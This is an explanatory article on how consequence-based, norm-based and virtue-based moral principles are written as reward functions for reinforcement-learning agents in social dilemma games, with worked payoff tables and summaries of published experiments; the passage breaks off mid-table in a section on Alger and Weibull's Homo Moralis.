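# Consequence-based, norm-based and virtue-based moral reward functions for reinforcement-learning agents

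## What is a moral reward function?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number after each act, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect higher numbers. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. For a program that plays backgammon, it might return 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A moral reward function has the same form, but its designer derives it from a moral principle, so it returns a higher number when the agent's act, or its result, fits that principle.

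An alternative to a moral reward function is to write out in advance what a machine may and may not do. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) argue that top-down constraints drawn from any one type of morality are very hard to define and can carry risks of their own. They prefer to let agents learn and to study what behaviour emerges. A person still picks the moral principle and turns it into a formula before training begins, so the agent learns only the behaviour. The formula can misrepresent the theory, or the agent can fail to learn the behaviour the formula is meant to produce, and either failure can occur without the other.

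### How a reward becomes behaviour

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, meaning the information available to it, and picks an action. It then gets a reward and enters a new state. Its policy is its rule for picking an action in each state. Training changes the policy but not the reward function.

The agent's target is the return, the sum of its rewards over time, and most designs count later rewards for less. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast they shrink:

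G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

With γ = 0.9, the value that Tennant and colleagues use, the next reward counts in full, the one after it counts for 90% of its value, and the eleventh for about 35%. If every reward is 3 and the rewards never end, the return is 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. With γ = 0, only the next reward would count.

There are many ways to find a policy with a high return. The 2023 experiments use Q-learning, one of the simplest. According to Royal Holloway, a college of the University of London, Christopher Watkins invented it in a PhD thesis, and the first rigorous proof that it converges came in 1992. The agent keeps a table with one entry for every pair of a state and an act. The entry Q(s, a) is its current estimate of the return it will get if it does act a in state s and chooses as well as it can from then on. After each step it corrects one entry:

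Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

R is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry for that state. The expression in brackets is the error, which is the return that now looks likely minus the return the agent had expected. The learning rate α (alpha) is the share of the error that the agent corrects in each update, here 0.01. If an entry is 20, the act earns 3, and the best entry for the new state is 25, the likely return is 3 + 0.9 × 25 = 25.5. The error is then 5.5, and the entry rises to 20.055, one of the thousands of small updates that make up learning.

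The table in these experiments has only eight entries. Two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect, and the state is the pair of moves they made in the previous round, so there are four states with two possible moves in each. The entries start at zero and come to hold everything the agent has learned. At first the agent moves at random. The share of random moves then falls steadily to zero, and the agent plays whichever move has the higher entry in the current state.

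Suppose that in the first round the agent defects while the other player cooperates, and the game gives a reward of 4. The entry for defecting in that state rises from 0 to 0.04. If a moral reward function returned −5 for the same move, the entry would fall to −0.05, and with enough repetitions the agent would learn to avoid defecting in that state. The rest of the algorithm stays the same, so any morality the agent has comes from R.

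The 1992 proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every act in every state and that the environment responds with fixed probabilities. Two agents that learn at the same time break the second condition. As Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, each learner treats the other as part of its environment, so the environment keeps changing from each learner's point of view. This is why work on moral rewards relies so heavily on simulation. Even with eight numbers per agent, it is often impractical to calculate from the two reward functions how a pair of learners will end up behaving.

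### Game reward and moral reward

The game reward, also called the extrinsic reward, is the payoff the agent gets from the game itself. The moral reward, also called the intrinsic reward, is computed by the agent from a moral principle. The history of these names is useful to know because readers can take them to mean more than they do.

Psychologists call motivation extrinsic when someone does something for a specific rewarding outcome, and intrinsic when they do it because it is enjoyable in itself, as in play. Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, applied this distinction to learning programs. They built a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey that made frightened sounds if the bell rang while the room was dark and the music was playing. Their agent earned an intrinsic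 reward when the light or sound changed, in proportion to how badly it had predicted the change. As its predictions improved, the reward shrank and the agent moved on to something harder. They name Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier work on curiosity as the closest precedent in machine learning.

Tennant and colleagues took over the idea that a reward can come from somewhere other than the task, but used it for moral rewards, which the playroom agent did not have. Unlike a reward for surprise, which fades with experience, their moral rewards stay the same however long the agent plays. The playroom agent also added its intrinsic reward to the extrinsic one, whereas each moral agent of 2023 learns from its moral reward alone. For some of these agents, game payoffs are still used, but only as an input to the moral reward. For example, the reward for promoting the good of both players depends on what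 both of them earned.

It is unclear how well the word "intrinsic" fits moral rewards. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) describes the meaning of intrinsic motivation for a computer, and its difference from extrinsic motivation, as still "a murky and controversial subject". A designer writes the moral reward formula, just as a designer writes the game's payoffs, and the agent has no say over either. It seems safest to read "intrinsic" as "not part of the game" and to leave open whether anything in the agent resembles caring about a thing for its own sake.

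### Three games that tempt players to defect

A social dilemma is a game in which each player's private interest pulls against the common good. In the versions here, two players choose at the same moment, without communicating, whether to cooperate or to defect. Tennant and colleagues use three, with these payoffs for each round (the player's own payoff comes first, the other player's second):

| Game | Both cooperate | Player cooperates, other defects | Player defects, other cooperates | Both defect |
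|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | 5, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 5, 5 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Leibo and colleagues give the conditions for a game of this kind to count as a social dilemma. Mutual cooperation must give each player a higher reward than mutual defection, a higher reward than cooperating alone, and a higher reward than the average of exploiting and being exploited. At least one of two temptations must also be present. Greed is the temptation to defect against a cooperating player because this gives a higher reward than mutual cooperation. Fear is the temptation to defect in case the other player does, because cooperating alone gives a lower reward than mutual defection.

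The Prisoner's Dilemma is named after a story about two suspects, each of whom can get a lighter sentence by informing on the other. In the game, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns a reward of 4 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, the rewards are 2 for defecting and 1 for cooperating. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect they get 2 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating.

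In the Volunteer's Dilemma, also known as Chicken, somebody has to bear a cost for the benefit of both players. Greed is a motive to hold back, because a player whose partner volunteers gets 5 by holding back and 4 by volunteering. Fear is not, because a player whose partner holds back gets 2 by volunteering and only 1 by holding back. The danger is that both players hold back in the hope of getting 5, and each gets 1.

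The Stag Hunt reverses this. Two hunters together can bring down a stag, and either can catch a hare alone. If one hunts the stag, the other gets 5 for helping and 4 for hunting hares, so neither gains by deserting. But if one hunts hares, the other gets only 1 for hunting the stag and 2 for hunting hares too, so a player defects here from lack of trust.

Playing many rounds changes the calculation, because a player can answer a defection with a defection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with γ = 0.9, an opponent might cooperate until the first defection and then always defect. Against this opponent, steady cooperation is worth 30. Defecting at once brings 4 now and 2 in every later round, for a total of 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22, so even a purely selfish player should cooperate. Against an opponent who always cooperates, steady defection is worth 40, so the selfish player should defect. An agent's behavior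 under a given reward function therefore depends a good deal on its opponent, which is the main reason for testing these agents in pairs.

Games this simple leave out much of what makes real dilemmas hard. Leibo and colleagues object that cooperating in them is a single action, whereas in life cooperation is a matter of degree and shows in a whole course of conduct. They built two grid games, one about gathering apples and one about hunting in a pack, in which agents have to learn how to cooperate or compete through many small movements. When reduced to four payoffs, both games turned out to be Prisoner's Dilemmas. Yet the same factor encouraged cooperation in one and discouraged it in the other, which a table of four payoffs could not have predicted.

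Another limitation is that the three 2023 games are better for distinguishing moral agents from selfish ones than for distinguishing between moral theories. In all three, mutual cooperation gives the pair the highest total (6, 8 and 10) and gives both players the same amount. It is also what a considerate person would choose and what most social norms would recommend.

### Three families of moral theory

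In *Consequentialism*, Vallentyne (2006) names three main approaches to moral theory: consequentialism, deontology and virtue theory. Work on moral rewards follows this division but simplifies all three approaches.

Consequentialists hold that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences, or on those of something connected with it, such as a general rule. The best-known version is the classic utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. On their view, an act is right if and only if nothing else the agent could have done would produce a greater surplus of good over bad for everybody combined, where pleasure is the only good and pain the only bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry divides this view into eleven claims, including that one should add up the good of different people, that everybody's good counts equally, and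 that an act is right only if its result is the best available. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so philosophers can accept some and reject others, and many have. In the entry's example, a classic utilitarian judges breaking a promise by its future effects on people and gives no separate weight to the fact that somebody promised. Critics have long complained that such a view would allow the many to exploit the few whenever this produced the greatest total good.

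Deontology is the ethics of duty, so a deontologist gives weight to the fact that somebody made a promise. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, summarize it as the view that right action rests on compliance with a rule or duty. Its central figure, Immanuel Kant, thought that moral duties bind every rational being, regardless of what the people around them approve of. Tennant and colleagues instead define an act as moral if it does not contradict the external norms of the agent's society. This departs from Kant, since a society may have norms that he would have condemned, and "norm-based" is the more accurate name for what they built. They also mention a standard worry that blind obedience to a norm can do harm if the norm is too narrow.

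Virtue ethics goes back to Aristotle and starts from character. A virtue, such as honesty, fairness or temperance, is a stable disposition that a person acquires through practice, typically a mean between two extremes. An honest person keeps a promise by habit, even when nobody would find out. For Ghasemi and Crowley, the hallmark of virtue is that the behaviour persists when incentives, partners or circumstances change. Tennant and colleagues also draw on the ideas that people differ in how much each virtue matters to them and that a virtue can concern either results or conduct. Fairness, for instance, can be judged by the shares people end up with, and kindness by how one treats people.

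### Two questions for sorting moral rewards

That last point means that virtue cannot be just a third category alongside outcomes and norms. Tennant and colleagues instead classify their rewards by whether they depend on outcomes or acts, and by whether the principle comes from society or from the agent's own character. They call the second distinction the source of the morality, which can be external or internal. They use both distinctions to define five moral agents, which they compare with a selfish agent that learns from the game reward.

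| Agent | What its reward depends on | Source of the principle |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Outcome: what both players earn together | External or internal |
| Deontological | Act: whether it defects on a player who cooperated in the round before | External |
| Virtue-equality | Outcome: how evenly the payoffs fall | Internal |
| Virtue-kindness | Act: whether it cooperates | Internal |
| Virtue-mixed | Both, through equality and kindness | Internal |
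| Selfish | Its own payoff | None |

The distinction between outcomes and acts matters in these games even though the two players' moves determine the payoffs. The kind agent's moral reward depends only on its own move. The deontological agent's also depends on the other player's previous move, which is already fixed when the agent chooses. Both agents therefore fully control their moral reward for the round. The utilitarian and equality agents' rewards also depend on the other player's current move, so they can make a well-meant move and still get a poor reward because the other player defected.

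The source of the principle makes no comparable difference, because no term in the update rule represents it. Two agents with the same formula will learn in the same way, whether one calls the principle a law of their society or a trait of their character. For example, Tennant and colleagues list the utilitarian agent under both headings. The label helps human readers interpret the agent. It is fair to ask of any design that claims to model virtue whether an internal source should amount to more than that.

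Putting all three families into the reward is not the most common design choice. Ghasemi and Crowley describe a field in which duties usually take the form of constraints on what the agent may do, and only concern for outcomes goes into the reward. This division reflects the textbook advice that a reward should express what the designer wants achieved and leave the means to the agent. A chess program, for example, should be rewarded for winning and never for capturing pieces, or it may learn to capture pieces and lose. A reward for acts deliberately departs from this advice because how the agent acts is what matters to a deontologist.

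The word "moral" is also used more loosely in this work than in ordinary speech. Tennant and colleagues apply it to any agent that is not selfish, though they grant that selfishness can also count as a moral outlook, a kind of rational egoism. Some philosophers would agree, since egoism is a form of consequentialism on the broader definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) keep the same two questions, list the selfish agent's source of morality as "none", and add three antisocial agents: one that seeks the lowest total payoff, one that earns its reward by betraying cooperators, and one that prefers unequal shares. The table lists a principle, a type and a source for these three as well.

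## How is concern for consequences written as a reward?

The utilitarian agent has the simplest reward based on consequences. After each round it adds the other player's payoff to its own:

R = own payoff + other player's payoff

Tennant and colleagues use this formula unchanged in all three games. It gives the following rewards:

| Game | Both cooperate | Agent cooperates, other defects | Agent defects, other cooperates | Both defect |
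|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 4 + 4 = 8 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Stag Hunt | 5 + 5 = 10 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with this reward gets 6 for cooperating and 5 for defecting if the other player cooperates. If the other player defects, it gets 5 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. Cooperating also earns more in the Volunteer's Dilemma (8 rather than 7 if the other player cooperates, and 7 rather than 2 if the other player defects) and in the Stag Hunt (10 rather than 5, and 5 rather than 4), so none of the three games is a dilemma for this agent.

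This is true of each round taken alone, but over many rounds a utilitarian agent can have a reason to defect if that makes the other player more cooperative later. For example, an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma might defect until someone defects in return, and always cooperate after that. With γ = 0.9, always cooperating with this opponent gives a return of 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50, while defecting once and then cooperating gives 4 + 0.9 × 60 = 58. Bentham defended punishment on similar grounds, as a harm justified only if it prevents a greater one.

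### If one player's points count for more

The case for cooperating depends on the payoffs. Suppose the agent's own payoffs count w times as much as the other player's:

R = w × own payoff + other player's payoff

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent facing a cooperator now gets 3w + 3 for cooperating and 4w + 1 for defecting. Facing a defector, it gets w + 4 for cooperating and 2w + 2 for defecting. In both cases, defecting earns more when w is greater than 2. With w = 3, for example, defecting against a cooperator earns 13, while cooperating earns 12.

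*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) turns this threshold into a measure of how hard a dilemma is. Each agent keeps a share of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest share that agents can keep and still all prefer to cooperate. For this Prisoner's Dilemma it is 2/3, so agents can count themselves twice as heavily as the other player and still prefer to cooperate. In one of the paper's games for seven agents, the group earned about 540 when each agent kept 29% of its reward, which means counting itself two and a half times as heavily as each of the others. The group earned only about 295 when each agent kept 33%, which means counting itself three times as heavily.

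A weight of 3 could mean that the agent is partial, which classic utilitarianism forbids, or that the designer recorded the two players' payoffs in different units. Tripling a selfish agent's payoffs does not change what it should do, because it still ranks the outcomes the same way. Tripling one player's payoffs can change a utilitarian agent's ranking, because that agent adds the two players' payoffs together. The sum makes sense only if a point is worth the same to both players. Philosophers and economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison. People's choices show which outcomes each of them prefers, but not how one person's gain compares with another's loss. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could settle such comparisons.

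Utilitarians usually reply that people make rough comparisons all the time, as when a parent decides which child needs help more. If a point does the agent three times as much good as it does the other player, perhaps because only the agent is starving, then defecting produces more good, and a utilitarian should want the agent to defect. On this view the formula is sound, but the designer has to know what the points stand for.

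In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) propose a way around the problem. In their example, one of two prisoners has an earlier conviction, which adds five years to any sentence. If both cooperate, one serves one year and the other six. An agent that compares the raw numbers finds a large inequality, even though both prisoners behaved equally well. Demir and colleagues therefore rescale each player's payoffs so that their worst outcome is 0 and their best is 1. Both cooperators then get 0.67. This is reasonable for the paper's purpose, which is to compare how cooperatively the players behaved. It is much less convincing as a measure of welfare, because the rescaled numbers no longer reflect the five extra years in prison.

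### If the highest total needs a loser

If both players' payoffs count equally again, but the payoff for exploiting in the Prisoner's Dilemma rises from 4 to 7, exploitation produces a total of 7 + 1 = 8, more than the 6 from mutual cooperation. A utilitarian agent should then defect against a cooperator (for a total of 8 rather than 6) and cooperate with a defector (8 rather than 4). Two such agents both get the highest reward when exactly one of them defects, whichever one it is.

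The altered game no longer meets Leibo and colleagues' conditions for a social dilemma, because mutual cooperation pays 3, less than the average of 4 from exploiting and being exploited. Those conditions exclude the games in which the highest total requires a loser. A utilitarian agent's good record in social dilemmas is therefore no evidence of how it would treat a potential loser in other games.

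John Rawls objected that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons. Someone may sensibly accept pain now for a greater benefit later, because the same person gets both. If the benefit goes to someone else, the person in pain gets nothing in return, yet the sum of pain and benefit is the same in both cases.

One utilitarian reply is that points are not welfare. An extra point usually adds more welfare for someone who has few, so adding up welfare favours equal shares more than adding up points does. If welfare grows with the logarithm of the payoff, mutual cooperation again has the higher total (2.20 against 1.95). But if it grows with the square root, exploitation still does (3.65 against 3.46), so the ranking depends on how quickly the benefit of extra points declines.

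Utilitarians can also point out that the players could take turns. Each would then average 4 points a round, which is better for both than steady cooperation. But the total is 8 a round whether they take turns or the same player always loses, so the utilitarian reward gives an agent no reason to prefer taking turns.

A bolder reply is to accept the result. The economist John Harsanyi asked what people would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected. Exploitation would give them an even chance of 7 or 1, which averages 4 and is better than the certain 3 from mutual cooperation. Rawls imagined a similar choice but thought that people deciding the basic rules of their society would look first at the worst position they might occupy, which is worth 1 under exploitation and 3 under mutual cooperation.

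### Rewards for helping the worst off

Rawls's reasoning leads to the maximin rule, which ranks outcomes by how the worst-off person fares:

R = the lower of the two payoffs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the maximin reward, which is the lower of the two players' payoffs, is 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 1 when one player exploits the other. Raising the payoff for exploiting to 7 doesn't change these rewards. Unlike a utilitarian agent, a maximin agent does better by defecting against a defector, because it is the worst-off player when it is exploited. Tennant and colleagues didn't train any of their 2023 agents on this reward and used the lower payoff only to measure how the games turned out.

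Many rules lie between the sum and the minimum. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a family of objectives with one adjustable parameter. The usual form of this family is the plain sum at 0, the sum of logarithms at 1, and maximin as the parameter grows without limit. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses the generalized Gini function, which sorts people from worst off to best off and gives the largest weight to the worst off. For two players, with weights that add up to 1, mutual cooperation beats exploitation in the altered game once the worse-off player's weight is above 2/3. With these payoffs, that is also the weight above which an agent in the original Prisoner's Dilemma should start answering defection with defection, because the rule also protects the agent when it is the worse-off player.

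A maximin reward is hard to learn from because it changes only when the worst-off agent's position improves, so most actions by most agents don't affect it (*DECAF*, 2025). *DECAF* therefore rewards every agent for a joint action that raises the minimum, and gives more to those that were at the bottom and moved up.

The designer also has to decide whether a fair chance can make up for an unfair result. Suppose a coin toss decides who exploits whom in the altered game. Each player's expected payoff is 4, so the coin toss ranks above mutual cooperation if the reward is the lower of the two expected payoffs. But one player always ends up with 1, so mutual cooperation ranks higher if the reward is the average of the lower payoff. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes the first approach and maximises the lowest expected return. *Inference-Time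 Policy Alignment* also applies its welfare function to expected returns.

### Rewards that mix self-interest with concern for others

The other well-known designs come from economics and psychology, where researchers use them to describe how people care about one another. All of them keep the agent's own payoff in the reward and add a term that depends on the other agents' payoffs.

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, use a weighted average, where c is how much the agent cares about the other player:

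R = (1 − c) × own payoff + c × other player's payoff

An agent with c = 0 is selfish. At c = 0.5 it ranks outcomes just as a utilitarian agent does, and at c = 1 it ignores its own payoff.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapt a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. For two players it is:

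R = own payoff − e × (amount the agent is behind) − g × (amount the agent is ahead)

Hughes and colleagues loosely call the two dislikes envy and guilt, hence the symbols e and g. In larger groups, the formula averages the gaps over all the other players. The equality reward of Tennant and colleagues drops the term for the agent's own payoff and measures only how evenly the payoffs are divided.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, use a measure from psychology called social value orientation. It expresses the division of payoffs as an angle, whose tangent is the others' average payoff divided by the agent's own. At 0° the agent gets everything, at 45° it gets as much as the others do on average, and at 90° it gets nothing. Each agent has a target angle and loses reward for missing it:

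R = own payoff − w × |target angle − actual angle|

With some plausible settings, these are the rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| Reward | Both cooperate | Agent cooperates, other defects | Agent defects, other cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Maximin | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Prosocial, c = 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Inequity aversion, e = 1, g = 0.5 | 3 | −2 | 2.5 | 2 |
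| Social value orientation, target 45°, w = 0.05 per degree | 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

All five rewards favour cooperating with a cooperator. Against a defector, the utilitarian and prosocial agents should still cooperate, while the other three should defect. With smaller weights, exploiting a cooperator can again earn more reward than cooperating, as it does for an inequity-averse agent with g below 1/3.

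### What agents with these rewards did

Peysakhovich and Lerer studied whether caring about the other player helps two learners to trust each other. In the Stag Hunt with the payoffs used here, a selfish player should hunt the stag only if the other is at least 50% likely to join. With c = 0.2, 20% is enough, and with c = 1/3 the player should hunt the stag however unlikely the other is to join. They proved that in all games of this kind, more concern on either side makes a pair more likely to settle on hunting together, and that one sufficiently prosocial player can be enough. Since the pair then earns more, caring about the other player benefits even the one who cares. The effect was weaker in larger groups. When five agents each played against all the others, one prosocial agent had little influence. In a game where success depended on the agent that tried least, coordination stayed poor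 even when all five were prosocial.

Hughes and colleagues used two games that became standard tests. In Cleanup, five agents collect apples, but apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean the water supply, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and an area picked bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points.

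Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups of five guilt-prone agents, two did most of the cleaning and the group collected many more apples, but a mostly selfish group would have taken advantage of such agents. Envy didn't help in Cleanup but did in Harvest, where one envious agent in five was enough because it fined those who picked too much. The fines wasted a huge amount of reward. Part of the benefit came from timing, because the moral reward arrives at once and the harm from overpicking takes much longer to show. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the moral reward, the benefit disappeared.

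In another experiment, agents played a game where the player with fewer apples could press a button to destroy the other player's uneaten ones. Envious agents pressed it, although they got no apples by doing so. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is the basis of a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake. A utilitarian agent would lose reward by pressing the button.

A high group total can also hide agents that get very little, as McKee and colleagues found when they trained populations of 30 agents, five of which played at a time. In a version of Harvest, altruistic agents with a target of 90° collected about 1,550 points per group, against about 590 for selfish ones. But on a scale from 0 (one agent gets everything) to 1 (equal shares), the altruists scored 0.29 and the selfish agents 0.90. The altruists' reward favoured leaving apples to others, so the few agents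 that ate them ended up with most of the points. In Cleanup, mixed populations with an average target of 75° did better than pure altruists, collecting about 1,940 points against 560 and sharing them far more equally.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, found a similar split in Cleanup. Their most productive agents were rewarded for their own apples plus the others' average, and a group of five collected 1,530 apples. The poorest agent got nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. This exploited minority emerged through learning, without anyone having to raise a payoff to 7. The best inequity-averse agents collected about 12% less but shared the apples and the cleaning almost equally.

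### What the designer has to supply

All these formulas need information that moral theory alone does not provide. Somebody has to decide who counts. In the Stag Hunt, neither the stag nor the hares have a payoff, though Bentham thought that animal suffering mattered. In larger groups, somebody must also decide whether the reward uses the sum of everybody's payoffs or the average. Peysakhovich and Lerer chose the average for one five-player game, because summing the payoffs of many players would make a prosocial agent practically ignore its own. *SocialJax* (2025) notes that when the whole group receives one common reward, agents struggle to work out which of their acts earned it, and some benefit from the others' efforts without contributing.

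The designer must also choose what to measure. Demir and colleagues trained ten agents in Harvest, half of whom earned 0.5 per apple and half 1.5. With ordinary inequity aversion, the low earners lost so much reward for being behind that they stopped moving. With social value orientation, they attacked the high earners to narrow the gap. Rescaling each agent's rewards to its own range and giving agents only local information about each other together removed these effects. In Cleanup, Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth twice as much to two of the five agents. These two ate about as many apples as the others under every reward tested, though a utilitarian would have wanted them to have more.

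The period over which rewards are compared also matters, because apples arrive at different moments. Comparing agents step by step would make whoever had just eaten seem better off. Hughes and colleagues instead compare running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. But an agent that has just cleaned the river still seems worse off, even though apples are about to grow for it. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) instead used future returns, in a formula that combines concern for others with concern for equality. Their agents collected more than inequity-averse ones and shared it more equally.

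Fairness can also apply across many games. In Escape Room, some agents must give up 1 point each to open a door so that others can leave and earn 10. Mohamed and colleagues found that the same agents gave up points every time. Keeping a record of past earnings spread the losses, but the group then earned only about a quarter of the best possible total. The choice of discount factor, γ, is also a moral one. Sidgwick held that happiness is equally valuable whenever it occurs, whereas any γ below 1 favours benefits that come sooner.

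Finally, the agent needs a way to know how others are doing. In the three simple games, the two moves determine both payoffs. Hughes and colleagues let every agent read the others' running totals, which would rarely be possible outside a simulation. In Mohamed and colleagues' work, agents see only what others do and what happens to them. Each agent learns to predict its own rewards, then estimates what it would have earned in the other's place. This was enough to produce cooperation in all three of their games, though in Harvest the agents that could see the true rewards collected more. Like the golden rule, the method can go wrong when others want different things. It also worked less well when agents saw only part of the map. Inequity-averse agents that used it to estimate the others' prospects reacted to inequalities that did not exist, and their cooperation collapsed.

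## How is a social norm written as a reward?

A reward based on consequences requires the agent to know how everyone is doing. A norm-based reward can make do with much less. The deontological agent of Tennant and colleagues needs only its own current move and the other player's previous one:

R = −ξ if the agent defects and the other player cooperated in the previous round

R = 0 otherwise

The Greek letter ξ (xi) stands for the penalty size, which they set to 5. The formula gives these rewards:

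| Other player's previous move | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | −5 |
| Defected | 0 | 0 |

The formula uses moves from two rounds, so the agent's state must include the other player's last move. Without it, the agent couldn't tell which defections would lose it 5 points and which would lose it nothing, and it would learn to cooperate all the time.

The formula contains no payoffs, so the table is the same for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Volunteer's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. It would not change if the payoff for exploiting rose from 4 to 7, or if cooperating began to hurt both players. The penalty also doesn't depend on whether anyone is exploited in the current round. If the other player cooperated last round and both now defect, the agent loses 5 points even though it has exploited nobody, yet it loses nothing for exploiting a player who defected last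 round and now cooperates.

### Why the penalty size makes no difference here

The agent can avoid every penalty by cooperating whenever the other player has just cooperated. The best possible return is therefore 0. A single breach makes the return negative, and no later reward can make up for it, because no reward is above zero. This holds for a penalty of 500 or 0.01 as much as for 5, and for any discount factor. (In other environments, one breach now might prevent several later ones, but here the agent can always avoid a breach by cooperating.)

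The agent has little to learn. Six of the eight entries in its learning table stay at zero, because the reward is zero and so is the best entry for the next state. The other two are for defecting after the other player has cooperated, one for each move the agent itself may have made in that round. The first breach lowers such an entry to −0.05, and after a hundred breaches it is about −3.17 and still approaching −5. Any value below zero is enough to rule out defecting, so one breach in each of the two states fixes the policy permanently. With a penalty of 0.05, both entries would be a hundred times closer to zero and the agent would make exactly the same moves.

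In their 2023 experiments, Tennant and colleagues also tried holding the share of random moves at 5% instead of starting it at 100%. Selfish and utilitarian agents playing against their own kind no longer learned a consistent strategy, but pairs of deontological agents still learned to cooperate.

Tennant and colleagues set the penalty at 5, close to the highest payoff in any of the games, to send a strong signal. Its size relative to the payoffs would matter if the agent added the penalty to its game reward, because the agent could then gain more from breaking the norm than it lost to the penalty. An agent that learns from the penalty alone has no game payoff to weigh against it.

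### After the other player defects

Once the other player has defected, both moves earn the agent 0 and still allow the best possible return, so it has no reason to prefer either. Against a fixed opponent that always defects, the deontological agent ended up defecting in half of the runs, which Tennant and colleagues attribute to random play. The selfish agent also learned always to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, yet the deontological agent cooperated with it and was exploited in all 100 runs. Since both moves score the same in either case, the difference must come from some detail of the training rather than the reward formula, perhaps the way the program breaks ties.

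Whether the missing guidance is a flaw depends on the norm the formula is meant to capture. Tennant and colleagues took theirs from *Social norms and human cooperation*, by the economists Fehr and Fischbacher (2004). Under this norm, called conditional cooperation, people should cooperate if others do, and may defect, but don't have to, if others defect. Equal rewards for cooperating and defecting in the second case express this well.

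A stricter designer could also deduct ξ for cooperating with a player who has just defected. The best policy would then be tit for tat, which copies the other player's previous move. Two such agents cooperate until one defects by mistake. After that, they take turns defecting while the other cooperates, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. The original formula allows forgiveness, though an agent trained on it forgives only by chance. Tennant and colleagues did not train an agent to punish defectors, and they name this as a question for later work.

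### How Kantian is the rule?

The deontological agent resembles Kant's moral person in one important way, because its reward depends on what it does and never on how things turn out. Its rule, however, comes from research on how people behave. Fehr and Fischbacher review experiments in which people decide how much of their own money to put into a group project. In one example, everybody ends up with 20 if nobody contributes and with 40 if everybody contributes everything, but each person earns more by holding back. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the two-player version in which each player must give all or nothing. The evidence suggests that human cooperation rests largely on the norm of conditional cooperation. This is a finding about what people do and expect of one another, and Kant denied that any such finding could establish a duty.

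Kant's own test concerns maxims, the personal rules on which people act. His best-known example is the rule of borrowing money on a false promise to repay it. If everybody followed this rule, nobody would believe such promises, so nobody could borrow money by making them. A person therefore cannot consistently want the rule to be a universal law, so it is wrong to act on it. Kant's test does not consider the other party's past behaviour, so lying to a liar is still wrong, whereas the deontological agent may freely defect against a partner who has defected.

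### The payoff if everyone did the same

Two economists have written something closer to the idea of universal law as a formula. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, describe a player who gives some weight to its own payoff and some to the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does. For two players:

U = (1 − κ) × actual payoff + κ × payoff if both players made the agent's move

The weight κ (kappa) is the agent's degree of morality. An agent with κ = 0 is selfish, and one with κ = 1 is called *homo kantiensis*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoff multiplied by κ is 3 if the agent cooperates and 2 if it defects, whatever the other player does. An agent that defects against a cooperator therefore gets (1 − κ) × 4 + κ × 2, and one that cooperates with a defector gets (1 − κ) × 1 + κ × 3.

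| κ | Both cooperate | Agent cooperates, other defects | Agent defects, other cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
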